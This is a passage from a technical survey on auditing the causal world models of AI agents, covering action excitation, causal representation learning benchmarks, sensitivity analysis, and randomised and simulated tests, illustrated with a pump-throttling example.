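The theorem states that if both margins are positive, every model that minimises prediction error recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection Q. The model's predictor then gives the correct average next state, Q(M × state + B × action), for every state and action, including actions that the behaviour policy almost never takes. The representation margin may not need to be positive. In simulations, errors changed smoothly as that margin passed through zero.

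The guarantee is for a perfectly trained model. A model with a small error on the training distribution can have a much larger one elsewhere. Take a single state variable, motor temperature, and a single action, how far the valve closes. Suppose the operators choose a setting that depends on the temperature plus a random variation with standard deviation σ = 0.1, so ρ = σ² = 0.01. Closing the valve by one more unit really lowers the next temperature by 0.3, but the model predicts that it will raise it by 0.1. The model can compensate by adjusting its use of the current temperature, so that it is exactly right at the operators' typical settings. Its mistake then affects only the small random variation:

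on-policy error: δ = 0.4² × 0.01 = 0.0016

counterfactual error, if the variation has variance 1: 0.4² × 1 = 0.16 = δ/ρ

The model is wrong about whether closing the valve heats or cools the motor, but this mistake produces an average squared error of only 0.0016 in the training data, for a temperature with variance 1. The counterfactual error is 100 times as large. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any δ above zero, some model with on-policy error δ has counterfactual error δ/ρ. This shows that errors of that size are possible when the alternative actions have variance 1. It doesn't mean that training will produce such a model, or that the error can't be larger.

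When σ = 0, the operators' setting depends on the temperature alone, and even a perfect fit reveals nothing definite about the valve. If the setting always equals the temperature and the next temperature averages 0.7 times the current one, the truth could be

next = 0.9 × temperature − 0.2 × setting, or

next = 0.5 × temperature + 0.2 × setting.

The equations give the same prediction for every entry in the log but predict opposite directions for the valve's effect. The data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, so the action's effect is not identifiable outside the observed behaviour.

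Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated systems that had two state variables and two action variables, observed through four nonlinear functions. They trained models on 100,000 transitions at values of σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At σ = 0, the models accurately predicted the results of the behaviour policy's own actions but made large errors for other actions. These errors shrank as σ rose, although the models recovered the state about equally well at every σ.

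The planning experiments show how this affects decisions. A planner considered 210 action sequences, each repeating one action for six steps, and picked the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to the goal. Zhang and colleagues then calculated where that sequence would actually end. Each of the 180 goals was a point that one of the sequences reached exactly, so a planner with a perfect model would have made no errors. With little variation in the training actions, the chosen sequence could finish far from its predicted endpoint. The average miss fell sharply as σ rose and almost disappeared when the actions varied freely.

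### Action excitation as an audit quantity

These results suggest that an auditor should report action excitation alongside a model's prediction error. Excitation is a graded version of Kori and Russo's condition that each action must sometimes occur in each state. A low error is evidence that the model has learned what actions do if excitation is high, but mostly reflects the operators' habits if excitation is near zero. Zhang and colleagues didn't propose the measure for audits, and nobody appears to have used it that way on a deployed agent.

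To calculate excitation, the auditor has to know everything the behaviour policy responded to. The pump log records no state, so the auditor would use the variance of throttling across all pumps, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Given wear, the variance is only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The other 0.09 comes from operators treating worn and sound pumps differently. If they had throttled every worn pump and no sound ones, the variance calculated from the log would still be 0.25, but the real excitation would be zero. A high value can therefore mean either that operators experimented or that they acted on something the log omits, and these have opposite implications for the agent.

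The problem is smaller when another AI system produced the data and its developers know what it observed and the probability it gave to each action. They can then calculate the variation directly. The auditor also doesn't have to name the model's internal variables, because holding a rotated state fixed is the same as holding the true state fixed. But if the encoder has dropped something the policy responded to, the calculation will overstate excitation, as it does for the pump log.

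The auditor must also choose a scale. Measuring the valve in percentages instead of fractions multiplies its variance by 10,000 without adding any information. A sensible approach is to compare the variation in the data with the range of actions the agent might take. For example, if valve position and motor speed always changed together, excitation would be zero in the direction that changes one without the other, but this would matter only if the agent might plan to change them separately.

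### Correct variables, wrong predictions

A model may have the right variables and still fail under new conditions, such as a deeper cut in flow than any in its training data. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that if two models in their framework agree under every observed condition, they also agree under a new one exactly when the relation between their latent variables still holds there. For example, data on small cuts would determine the effect of a deep one if the effect had to be proportional to the size of the cut, but not if it could follow any curve.

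In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) raise a more basic problem. An intervention is an operation in a mathematical model, while an agent carries out physical actions, so something has to specify which actions count as which interventions. They call a model interventionally valid if every action that counts as a given intervention has the results the model predicts for that intervention.

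They illustrate the difficulty with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5 and finds that A has changed too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when the results match the model, no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that four reasonable-sounding requirements together imply this circular rule. One requirement is that an action which behaves like an intervention should count as that intervention.

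One way out is to judge an action by what it does to the variable it targets. Roughly, an action counts as "set A to this distribution" if it changes A, gives it that distribution and creates no dependence that the graph rules out. A model can then fail a test, even if the data identified it. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with two variables, which could stand for the cut in a pump's flow and the temperature of its motor. Both have variance 1 in every row:

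| Situation | Mean cut in flow | Mean temperature | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Engineer turns down the pump's drive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| External system controls the temperature | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent closes a valve | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose a model learns from the top three situations, through sensors that mix the two variables linearly. Turning down the drive shifts the cut by 1 and temperature by 0.5, as it would if temperature were half the cut plus noise. The external system makes temperature independent of the cut. Each action is a perfect intervention on one variable, so the theorem for linear systems applies, and the data identify the model up to the order and scale of its variables. The identified model has an arrow from the cut to temperature with a coefficient of 0.5.

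The agent then closes the valve. The cut has the same distribution as when the engineer turned down the drive, so the two actions count as the same intervention under the rule above, and the model predicts a mean temperature of 0.5. The real mean is 1, because the valve also heats the motor directly. Every condition of the identifiability theorem held, but those conditions concerned only the actions in the training data, which did not include closing the valve.

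A defender of the model could object that it isn't wrong, because closing the valve was never an intervention on flow alone. That is fair, but it doesn't help the plant, because the agent relied on the model's prediction when it chose the valve. Jørgensen and colleagues answer that validity requires an assumption about all the actions someone might take. If each action changes only one variable's mechanism, a model identified up to order and a rescaling of each variable will also be valid under their rule. An auditor would therefore want to list the agent's possible actions and check each for side effects. The controlled world models of Zhang and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they take the physical command as an input, so they can learn the valve's side effects from data in which someone closes it. The problem returns if the agent gets a new valve, or if it plans in terms of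 "less flow" and leaves another system to decide how to achieve it.

The choice of variables can make a valid model impossible. Jørgensen and colleagues use a simplified example in which one type of cholesterol, LDL, raises a heart-disease score by 2 per unit and another, HDL, lowers it by 1. A model that records only total cholesterol learns from observational data that each unit raises the score by 0.5. But a treatment that adds one unit of total cholesterol raises the score by 2 if that unit is LDL and lowers it by 1 if it is HDL. A model in which the score affects total cholesterol instead is also invalid. An agent that had merged two kinds of pump wear into one internal variable would have the same problem, and more data on that variable would not solve it.

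## How causal representation learning performs, and how it compares with sensitivity analysis

The identifiability theorems describe a perfectly trained model with unlimited data and every assumption met. Researchers have turned several into training methods, and two recent benchmarks test whether those methods recover known causes from images. So far the methods mostly don't, which matters to an auditor choosing between them and sensitivity analysis.

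### A real system with known causes

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a light tunnel, a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. Its five settings are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A computer chose them, so the researchers knew the true causes of every image.

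The physics is simple. Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the light settings until the camera is overexposed, and the filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them. A small neural network trained with the true settings recovered all five from new images with an R² of 0.976, where R² is the share of variation explained. The images therefore contained the information, and the test was whether a method could find it without being given the true settings. The researchers also wrote the causal model that generated the settings, so the test covers only how causes produce images, not assumptions about how real causes affect one another.

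One method, from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, uses contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell images taken under an intervention from ordinary ones. The method received 10,000 ordinary images, plus 10,000 for each setting taken while the computer shifted that setting's average. The researchers then ran it again on a simulated copy of the tunnel, a program that turns the same settings into images without noise.

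| Contrastive learning | Real images | Simulated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation coefficient (1 is perfect) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Errors in the causal graph (0 is perfect) | 7.6 | 2.0 |

The mean correlation coefficient pairs each true variable with a different learned variable, choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation, and averages the absolute correlations. The researchers kept as many arrows in the learned graph as the true graph has, so each wrong arrow adds two errors, one for itself and one for the true arrow that is missing. The method therefore got one arrow wrong on the simulated copy and almost four on the real images. Its five training runs on the real images started from different random points and produced very different graphs.

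Gamella and colleagues attribute the gap to noise. The light flickers, the sensors add errors, and the filters change the relative strength of these two sources of noise. The method assumes that each combination of settings produces exactly one image, and noise may stop it from detecting the interventions. This is plausible, but the simulator also smooths away some fine detail around the filters, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

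The multiview method compares different kinds of measurement and keeps what they have in common. The camera and the light sensors both respond to the three colours, and the method recovered these fairly well. The camera and an angle sensor have one filter angle in common, but the method failed to find it in the images, even though the sensor measures it almost directly. The same image network reached an R² of 0.993 when the researchers trained it on the correct angles. They tentatively suggest that colours are easier to find because an image stores them in separate channels, whereas the angles affect the image more subtly.

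CITRIS, the third method, learns from a sequence of images and a record of which setting each intervention changed. It assigns a group of learned variables to each setting. The average R² between a setting and its own group should be near 1 but was 0.092. The highest R² between a setting and a wrong group should be near 0 but was 0.620. Gamella and colleagues could not determine why CITRIS performed poorly.

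Neither multiview learning nor CITRIS did noticeably better on the simulated copy, so noise can't be the main reason for their failures. The researchers suspect that the methods failed partly because their assumptions were broken and partly because training never reached the solution the theorems describe. They had first checked that their code worked on the kind of synthetic data used in the original papers, and changing the training settings made little difference. They tested only one method of each type, chosen partly for having usable code. They also point out that only failure is informative here, since a method that passed could still fail on a more complicated system.

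### Simulated scenes and broken assumptions

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built *CausalVerse*, a larger benchmark of 24 realistic simulated scenes, including falling objects, robots and traffic. They ran four methods on three sets of images without ensuring that the methods' assumptions held, much like an engineer who didn't know whether they did. They used a network trained with the correct answers as an upper limit on performance.

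| Method | Why component-by-component recovery is not guaranteed | Mean correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the answers | Not applicable | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | Too few environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | Theory covers only groups of variables | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | Theory covers only groups of variables | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | Causal graph may have too many arrows | 0.26 | 0.32 |

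R² is high if the learned variables jointly contain the information about the true ones, while the mean correlation is high only if each learned variable closely tracks a different true one. Most of these methods kept the information but failed to separate the variables. On two sets of videos, five methods designed for sequences had mean correlations between 0.17 and 0.25.

The sufficient-change method learns from differences between environments and needs at least 2n + 1 environments for n changing variables. When Chen and colleagues gave it images with the wrong environment labels, its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. When they generated a new set of images with enough environments, its mean correlation clearly improved. Meeting the method's assumptions is therefore worthwhile, but an auditor with data from four plants may be unable to do so.

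Later work has improved on these results. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, kept the causal constraints of two methods and changed only the training task. Replacing image reconstruction with a contrastive task raised the mean correlation from 0.48 to 0.62 for images of a ball on a slope, and from 0.25 to 0.36 for videos of a robot. Replacing it with reconstruction of hidden parts of the images lowered the scores to 0.38 and 0.08, respectively. Li and colleagues have no theory of which task suits which constraint, so for now engineers have to test the tasks on data where they already know the causes.

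*CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the light-tunnel data differently, to predict how the red light affects a sensor while the filter angles are hidden from the model. This prediction answers a useful causal question, but it doesn't require recovering the angles.

### Scores that mislead

Measures of recovery also rely on assumptions. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the usual measures on encoders built to have known quality. The most popular measure was the mean correlation coefficient, which 25 of the 62 papers in their review used. Some of its errors persist however large the sample is. Others shrink with more data, such as the score of 0.83 for random numbers when there were half as many learned variables as samples.

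For a false positive, suppose that an encoder watches pumps and outputs two variables:

first output = wear + 0.8 × vibration

second output = 0.8 × wear + vibration

Wear and vibration each have variance 1, and the correlation between them is c. The measure pairs the first output with wear and the second with vibration. Following the derivation by Joshi and colleagues, the correlation within each pair is

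(1 + 0.8c) / √(1.64 + 1.6c).

If wear and vibration are unrelated (c = 0), the encoder scores 0.78. If c = 0.9, it scores 0.98, although it mixes the variables in the same way. An engineer who reduced vibration by one unit without repairing the pump would see the supposed wear variable fall by 0.8. Causes are usually correlated with their effects, so a misleadingly high score is likely in the systems that causal representation learning is meant for.

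The measure can give a false negative. Suppose an encoder is meant to recover the angle of a pump's shaft, which is equally likely to be anything from −180 to 180 degrees, and it outputs the angle's sine and cosine. Together these determine the angle exactly, but the measure pairs the angle with only one of them. The correlation between the angle and its sine is √6/π, or about 0.78, so this perfect encoder scores well below the mixed one.

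The measure can also miss omitted variables. In the version that Joshi and colleagues tested, an encoder that recovered only one of ten causes scored 1.0, because only matched pairs count. They advise comparing every score with that of a random encoder, and using R² when the true variables are correlated. R² avoids the false positive only in a limited sense. It would give the mixed pump encoder a perfect score, because the two equations can be solved for wear and vibration, so an auditor can't use it to check whether the agent has a separate variable for wear.

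These problems make the light-tunnel scores harder to interpret but don't invalidate them. Correlations among the settings may have raised both of the contrastive method's scores, but they can't explain the gap between 0.285 and 0.891, because the settings followed the same distribution in both tests.

### Two ways to handle many possible models

Causal representation learning and sensitivity analysis both start with data that many causal models could explain. Causal representation learning adds assumptions until the remaining models differ only in harmless ways. Sensitivity analysis keeps every model consistent with both the data and a stated limit on the unobserved variables, and reports the range of their answers. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) points out that without such a limit, the bounds on this range would be of little use to an auditor.

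| | Causal representation learning | Sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes as given | How causes produce observations, and that the data vary in the required ways | A named action and outcome, and a limit on hidden confounding |
| What it outputs | A model, up to an equivalence class | An interval for an effect, or the confounding needed to change a decision |
| What happens if its assumptions fail | Learned variables may mix several causes or omit one | The interval may miss the true effect |
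| What data it needs | Usually many observations from interventions, several environments, matched views or sequences | An ordinary log in which each action sometimes occurs in each recorded situation |
| Whether it handles unnamed variables | Yes, but someone has to work out what they represent | Only as hidden confounders; the action and outcome need names |

Both methods can fail without warning. If the auditor of the pump agent assumed Λ = 1.2 in Tan's model, the interval for the failure rate under throttling would be 0.229 to 0.275, and the auditor could not tell from the log that the true rate is 0.175. But the mistake is in one number, Λ, which a plant engineer can dispute and the auditor can change. In representation learning, the broken assumption can be something as obscure as flicker in a lamp, and its effect is hard to see. An auditor without the true settings of the light tunnel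 could not have calculated either 0.285 or 0.891.

Assuming the wrong structure can also make a method discard useful information. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, discuss methods that make predictions robust by requiring some relationship to stay the same in every environment. Which relationship should stay the same depends on the causal structure. If a disease causes symptoms, a method can reasonably discard whatever differs between hospitals among patients with the same diagnosis, but if the recorded features cause the outcome, the same rule can discard the causal signal. Their method chooses among three structures by looking for the one whose rule it can satisfy while still predicting well. This helps only if the true structure is close to one of the three, and the method is for prediction in new environments, not for recovering hidden variables.

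### Which makes a better basis for an audit

Sensitivity analysis is practical because an auditor can apply it to the existing log and relate the result directly to the agent's decision. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) already bases an audit on a variant of Tan's model and uses informal benchmarking to judge which limits are plausible.

Sensitivity analysis also has serious weaknesses. Its bounds on long sequences of decisions may be too wide to use, and its standard measures cover only confounding. An interval for the effect of throttling also gives no information about what would happen if an engineer fitted a new valve.

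There is a stronger case for representation learning than for sensitivity analysis when an agent sees only pixels, because sensitivity analysis requires someone to define an action and an outcome first. With a correctly recovered model, an engineer could also answer questions about many interventions at once and see which mechanism is wrong. Supporters of representation learning can fairly say that the theory is young and that poor engineering partly explains the benchmark failures. Gamella and colleagues themselves argue that researchers should put as much effort into reliable software as into relaxing the theorems' assumptions.

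Sensitivity analysis is currently the better foundation for auditing an agent that is about to take over a plant. The evidence from the light tunnel and *CausalVerse* is too weak for an auditor to treat a learned variable as the real one. Representation learning can still suggest variables that nobody had named, which the auditor can then check against measurements at the pumps.

### Bounding effects over learned variables

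An agent with a camera might seem to solve the problem of hidden wear, if wear is visible and the agent learns a variable for it. But the variable has to be very accurate. Suppose the agent learns a yes-or-no label that is right for 90% of worn pumps and 90% of sound ones, which gives it a correlation of 0.8 with true wear. The auditor calculates failure rates separately for the pumps with each label and averages them:

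| Accuracy of the wear label | Adjusted failure rate, throttled | Adjusted failure rate, left alone |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| 95% | 19.5% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

With the 90% label, throttling still looks very slightly harmful. Under these assumptions, a correlation that would be an excellent result on *CausalVerse* isn't enough to correct the agent's decision.

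*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes treating learned variables as imperfect proxy measurements of the true causes. An auditor who took this approach would want to bound the confounding that remains after adjusting for the proxies.

The closest published method seems to be that of Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*. They study networks that compress a patient's record into a few numbers before estimating the effect of a treatment. Compression can discard a confounder, so that a recorded cause becomes hidden from the part of the network that makes the estimate. Their method has three steps:

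1. Estimate each patient's odds of treatment from the full record, and again from the compressed version.
2. Use the largest ratio between the two, among patients with similar compressed records, as the confounding limit in Tan's model.
3. Calculate bounds on the effect, and defer the decision if they include zero.

The limit comes from the data, so nobody has to guess it. In one synthetic test, a standard network that compressed each record to a single number made the wrong treatment decision 30.8% of the time. With the bounds, the error rate among the decisions it didn't defer was 12.9 percentage points lower. The bounds lowered the error rate in most other tests but raised it in a few.

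The method assumes that the full record contains every confounder, and its compressed numbers need not correspond to real causes, so it does not combine the two traditions. A method that did would bound effects over variables that causal representation learning has identified, while allowing for causes that no sensor recorded. Such a method still seems to be only a proposal.

An auditor could adapt the calculation to an agent by predicting the operators' actions first from full camera images and then from the agent's internal features. Suppose the odds of throttling differ by a factor of at most 1.5 between the two predictions. The auditor might also assume that sounds the camera couldn't record changed the operators' odds by a factor of at most 2. Multiplying these factors gives a total limit of Λ = 3. The first factor is an estimate and the second is a judgement, so reporting them separately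 would show the plant's engineers which one to question.

The resulting bounds may be wide, even with a good encoder. Among pumps that the 90% label marks as worn, the odds of throttling are 0.74/0.26 = 2.85. A sound pump wrongly marked as worn has odds of only 0.25, lower by a factor of 11.4. Λ has to be large enough to cover that pump, so it rises from 4 without the label to 11.4 with it. The bounds on the failure rate under throttling widen from 0.156–0.531 to 0.132–0.589, even though the label removes about half of the bias. A version of Tan's model that allows separately for a few extreme cases might do better, but it would first have to be tested on learned variables.

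## Testing world models by intervening

Sensitivity bounds and refutation tests use existing data. If an auditor can act on the pumps, a randomised experiment gives a more direct answer, because the auditor can change something and compare the result with what the agent's model predicted. Nobody has to think of wear beforehand or guess how strongly it influenced the operators.

### A randomised audit of the pump agent

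The audit could run as follows:

1. Choose an intervention that the agent might make and that the log leaves in doubt. Throttling qualifies, because a fairly weak confounder could reverse the agent's choice.
2. Record the model's forecasts before the trial. The pump agent forecasts a failure rate of 25% with throttling and 16% without.
3. Toss a coin for each pump to decide whether to throttle it.
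4. Compare the two groups with each other and with the forecasts.

Because the coin decides which pumps are throttled, wear no longer affects the choice, so on average 17.5% of the throttled pumps will fail and 25% of the others. Recording the forecasts first stops the developers from explaining away the result later. The trial also has to use the same physical action that the agent will use, because cutting the flow another way may have different effects, as the valve example of Jørgensen and colleagues showed.

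For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level, the number of pumps in each group must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.175 and 0.25 this gives 7.84 × 0.332 / 0.005625, or about 460 pumps per group. An effect half as large would need roughly four times as many.

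Showing that the agent is wrong takes far fewer pumps. The agent predicts that throttling raises the failure rate by nine percentage points, but throttling actually lowers it by 7.5. About 100 pumps per group would usually be enough to detect this 16.5-point gap. The full trial is needed only to show that throttling helps. Roughly 196 of its 920 pumps would fail, about seven more than if the operators had made the decisions as usual.

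Ruling out rare harms takes many more trials. If an action causes a disaster with probability p, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can exclude a probability of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%, which takes about 30,000 trials without a disaster. After only 460 such trials, the probability could still be as high as 1 in 150.

Even a safe action can fail such a test. An action that causes a disaster once in 100,000 trials, a tenth of the limit, would still cause at least one in 30,000 trials about a quarter of the time. If disasters also happen without the action, the auditor needs a comparison group too, and detecting an increase from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 trials per group. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble deployment conditions.

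### Experiments in a simulator

Few plants would allow 30,000 trials of a dangerous action, so auditors will often use a simulator instead, which then needs its own audit. A simulator trained on the operators' log would return failure rates of 25% and 16%, and the pump agent would pass with a perfect score. Wang and colleagues note that a simulator built from physical equations may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. They add that simulated tests are worth less when the simulator isn't independent of the system under test.

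A simulator allows an experiment that is impossible in a real plant. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save a simulator's complete state, including its random-number generator, and run it forward with one action. They then restore the saved state and run it again with a different action. Since everything else is identical, the difference between the two futures is the effect of changing the action in that state.

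Testing with such pairs requires a much smaller sample. In the structural model of the pump given at the start, throttling prevents a failure in 7.5% of pairs and never causes one. Six pairs with differing outcomes are significant at the 5% level if all six differ in the same direction, so about 105 pairs would be enough for a test that would otherwise need 920 real pumps.

However, the result for each pair depends on an assumption that no real experiment can check. Resani and Shi acknowledge that real trials share neither the exact state nor the noise. As in the insurer's example, two mechanisms can give the same failure rates but different outcomes for individual pumps. If a simulator has the right failure rates, an auditor could trust its average effect but not its account of what would have happened to a particular pump.

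### Accurate models that fail after a change

In an early test of this kind, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. A transformer trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of new trips and usually found the shortest path. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of its turns with random legal ones. The share of valid routes fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%.

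A transformer trained on random walks through the city still gave valid routes every time when detours replaced 10% of its turns, and 74% of the time when they replaced 75%. Action excitation probably explains much of the difference, because the position and destination almost determine the next turn on a shortest route, so the training data contain little about where other turns lead. Yet both transformers chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time on ordinary routes.

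Vafa and colleagues also show that such a score can mean little. In one hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, will name a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for planetary orbits. Its transformer predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. They found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

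The network's design may explain part of this failure. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that the original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. When they used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, transformers learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When they also limited each prediction to the most recent positions, the transformers represented forces instead.

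For an undisturbed planet, continuing the ellipse and calculating the force give the same forecast, so ordinary orbits can't show which method a model uses. If a rocket pushed the planet, an ellipse fitted to its whole history would mix positions from two orbits, while the force law would still apply.

Traffic simulation has more immediate consequences, because developers want to train driving software inside learned simulators. The usual benchmark scores realism by comparing simulated speeds, distances and collisions with recordings. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) first let each model control every vehicle. They then made the car that the driving software would control replay its recorded path, while the model controlled the rest. Since the car had actually followed that path, a good simulator should stay realistic. The researchers counted a scene as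 "confused" if its realism score fell by more than 0.05.

| Traffic model | Realism with every vehicle simulated | Scenes confused by the replay |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |

In one scene, the replayed car stopped for a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. Driving software trained in that simulator would learn not to stop at junctions. GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots for realism but was confused twice as often. SMART scored highest for realism and was hardly affected, so a high realism score neither rules out a hidden fault nor implies one. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's robustness to its training, in which it never controlled all the vehicles.

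They applied a similar idea to TrafficBots by making a random 10% of vehicles follow their recorded paths during training. The share of confused scenes fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, while realism dropped slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655. Anyone choosing between the two versions by realism alone would have picked the worse simulator. The replay test only covers what the driver actually did, because the recordings can't show how other traffic would have reacted if the car had braked a second later.

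### Finding the cause of a failure

A failed test may not show which part of a model is wrong. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues concluded that their transformers were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the transformer trained on random walks and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity at least 90% of the time.

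They also intervened on the map. When they replaced the encoded position with a different intersection one move from the destination, the transformer chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes. When they inserted random intersections instead, it chose that turn only 8% of the time. The transformer therefore used its map. Most of its illegal turns came from losing track of its position, especially on long routes with far to go, which were very rare in training. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

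The transformer trained on shortest routes did have a poor map; only 12.7% of its intersections met the same standard. The 2024 diagnosis was therefore right about that model but overstated the other model's flaws. An auditor of a pump agent could make the same mistake, because an agent that chooses badly might be wrong about the effect of throttling, or might be right about the effect but misjudge which pumps are worn.

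### Where causal structure helped

If world models fail because they lack causal structure, adding it should make an agent safer. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested this in artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables with known mechanisms. A planner used a learned model to simulate six candidate actions over three steps. It rejected actions with unsafe predicted results and did nothing if it rejected all six. Madapathi changed only the model. A score of 0 means as few safety violations as a planner with the true mechanisms, and 1 means as many as a planner that assumes actions have no effect.

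| Model | 10 variables | 10 variables, two set at once | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph over the measured variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best model without a causal graph | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Causal graph over learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Causal structure had a clearer advantage for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. A model with a separate mechanism for each variable can combine effects it learned one at a time. The training actions were random, so this benefit did not come from removing hidden confounding. Even with the true graph, the score for 10 variables was 0.24, and Madapathi attributes the remaining errors to noisy measurements and imperfectly learned mechanisms.

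The model with causal structure over learned variables did worse than one with no causal structure. It carried out "set variable 3" by setting its own third variable, which didn't have to correspond to the system's third variable. Its error in predicting the next observation was 0.033, close to the 0.030 of the model that used the measured variables, but it led the planner to nearly three times the excess violations.

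An earlier version of the study reported that the causal model cut safety violations 36-fold compared with a transformer. Madapathi withdrew this claim after finding that the model had learned an empty graph in every run. The true graph had only eight links, so missing all of them counted as just eight errors, which looked like a good result.

The original safety test couldn't reveal this because every action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so a model with no causal links could pass. The unsafe values also lay outside the range of the training actions, and when Madapathi moved them inside it, the transformer's violation rate dropped from 15.6% to 2.0%. An auditor would repeat the mistake by testing only whether throttling reduces a pump's flow. The test has to include effects further down the causal chain, such as motor temperature and failure.

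### Language-model agents with causal graphs

Language-model agents often use separate modules, such as one for payments and one for shipping. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) prove that hidden confounding can leave a model fitted to observations with an error under intervention that more data cannot remove. In their artificial system, strengthening the confounding raised this model's squared error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at about 0.040.

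The benefit was much less consistent when they gave causal information to agents. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in a simulated household and in two customer-service settings:

| World model given to the agent | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Sequence model without causal structure | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Causal model without intervention | Not reported | 23.8 | 13.7 |
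| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose, their full method | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

In the household test, the agent completed one more task out of 134 with the true graph than with no world model. In a separate retail test, highlighting the current goal raised success with the true graph from 45% to 75% without changing the graph. An agent can evidently have the correct causal information and fail to use it. CausalCompose also checks an action's prerequisites and compares predicted with actual results, so its higher scores don't measure the value of the graph alone. The main tables give no confidence intervals. The runs cost only one to three cents each, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

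Song and Cai also calculate how many trials it takes to find every causal link. If each trial has a probability q of including the relevant action and a probability r of detecting the response, then

trials per link ≥ ln(number of links / δ) / (q × r)

is enough to find them all with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten links, q = 0.5, r = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that means 53 trials per link. But the formal rule accepts a link after a single detected response, so the theorem does not limit the number of false links.

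A more serious problem for an audit is that CausalCompose treats the agent's past actions as interventions. This is safe only if those actions were unconfounded, and the pump operators' actions were confounded.

### Training on the effects of actions

Resani and Shi used their paired simulations for training as well as testing. In one artificial system, four objects affected one another in a ring, and three irrelevant variables tended to change along with the action. A model that had to route each action through a single variable chose an irrelevant one in every test case. When they also trained it on which variable changed first in the paired runs, it found the right object 99.95% of the time. However, the model with the lowest prediction error had no mechanism for locating the action.

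Prediction error also barely changed when observations were too infrequent to identify direct causal links. As the researchers increased the number of cause-and-effect steps between observations, the score for recovering those links fell from 0.999 to 0.337, where 1 is perfect. If throttling affects flow and then temperature between two readings, an auditor can't tell from the log whether throttling also heats the motor directly.

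Training on paired differences even made ordinary prediction worse when the data were images of a simulated robot pushing a block. Compared with a model trained on the same runs without comparing them, the model trained on differences had about 20% less error in predicting the effects of actions under altered physics, but over 50% more error in predicting what happened next. An auditor who ranked the two by ordinary accuracy would have chosen the model that was worse at predicting the effects of its actions. This trade-off isn't inevitable. When Resani and Shi instead applied the method briefly to an already trained model, ordinary error changed by between −4% and +2%, and error in predicting effects under altered physics fell by 13%.

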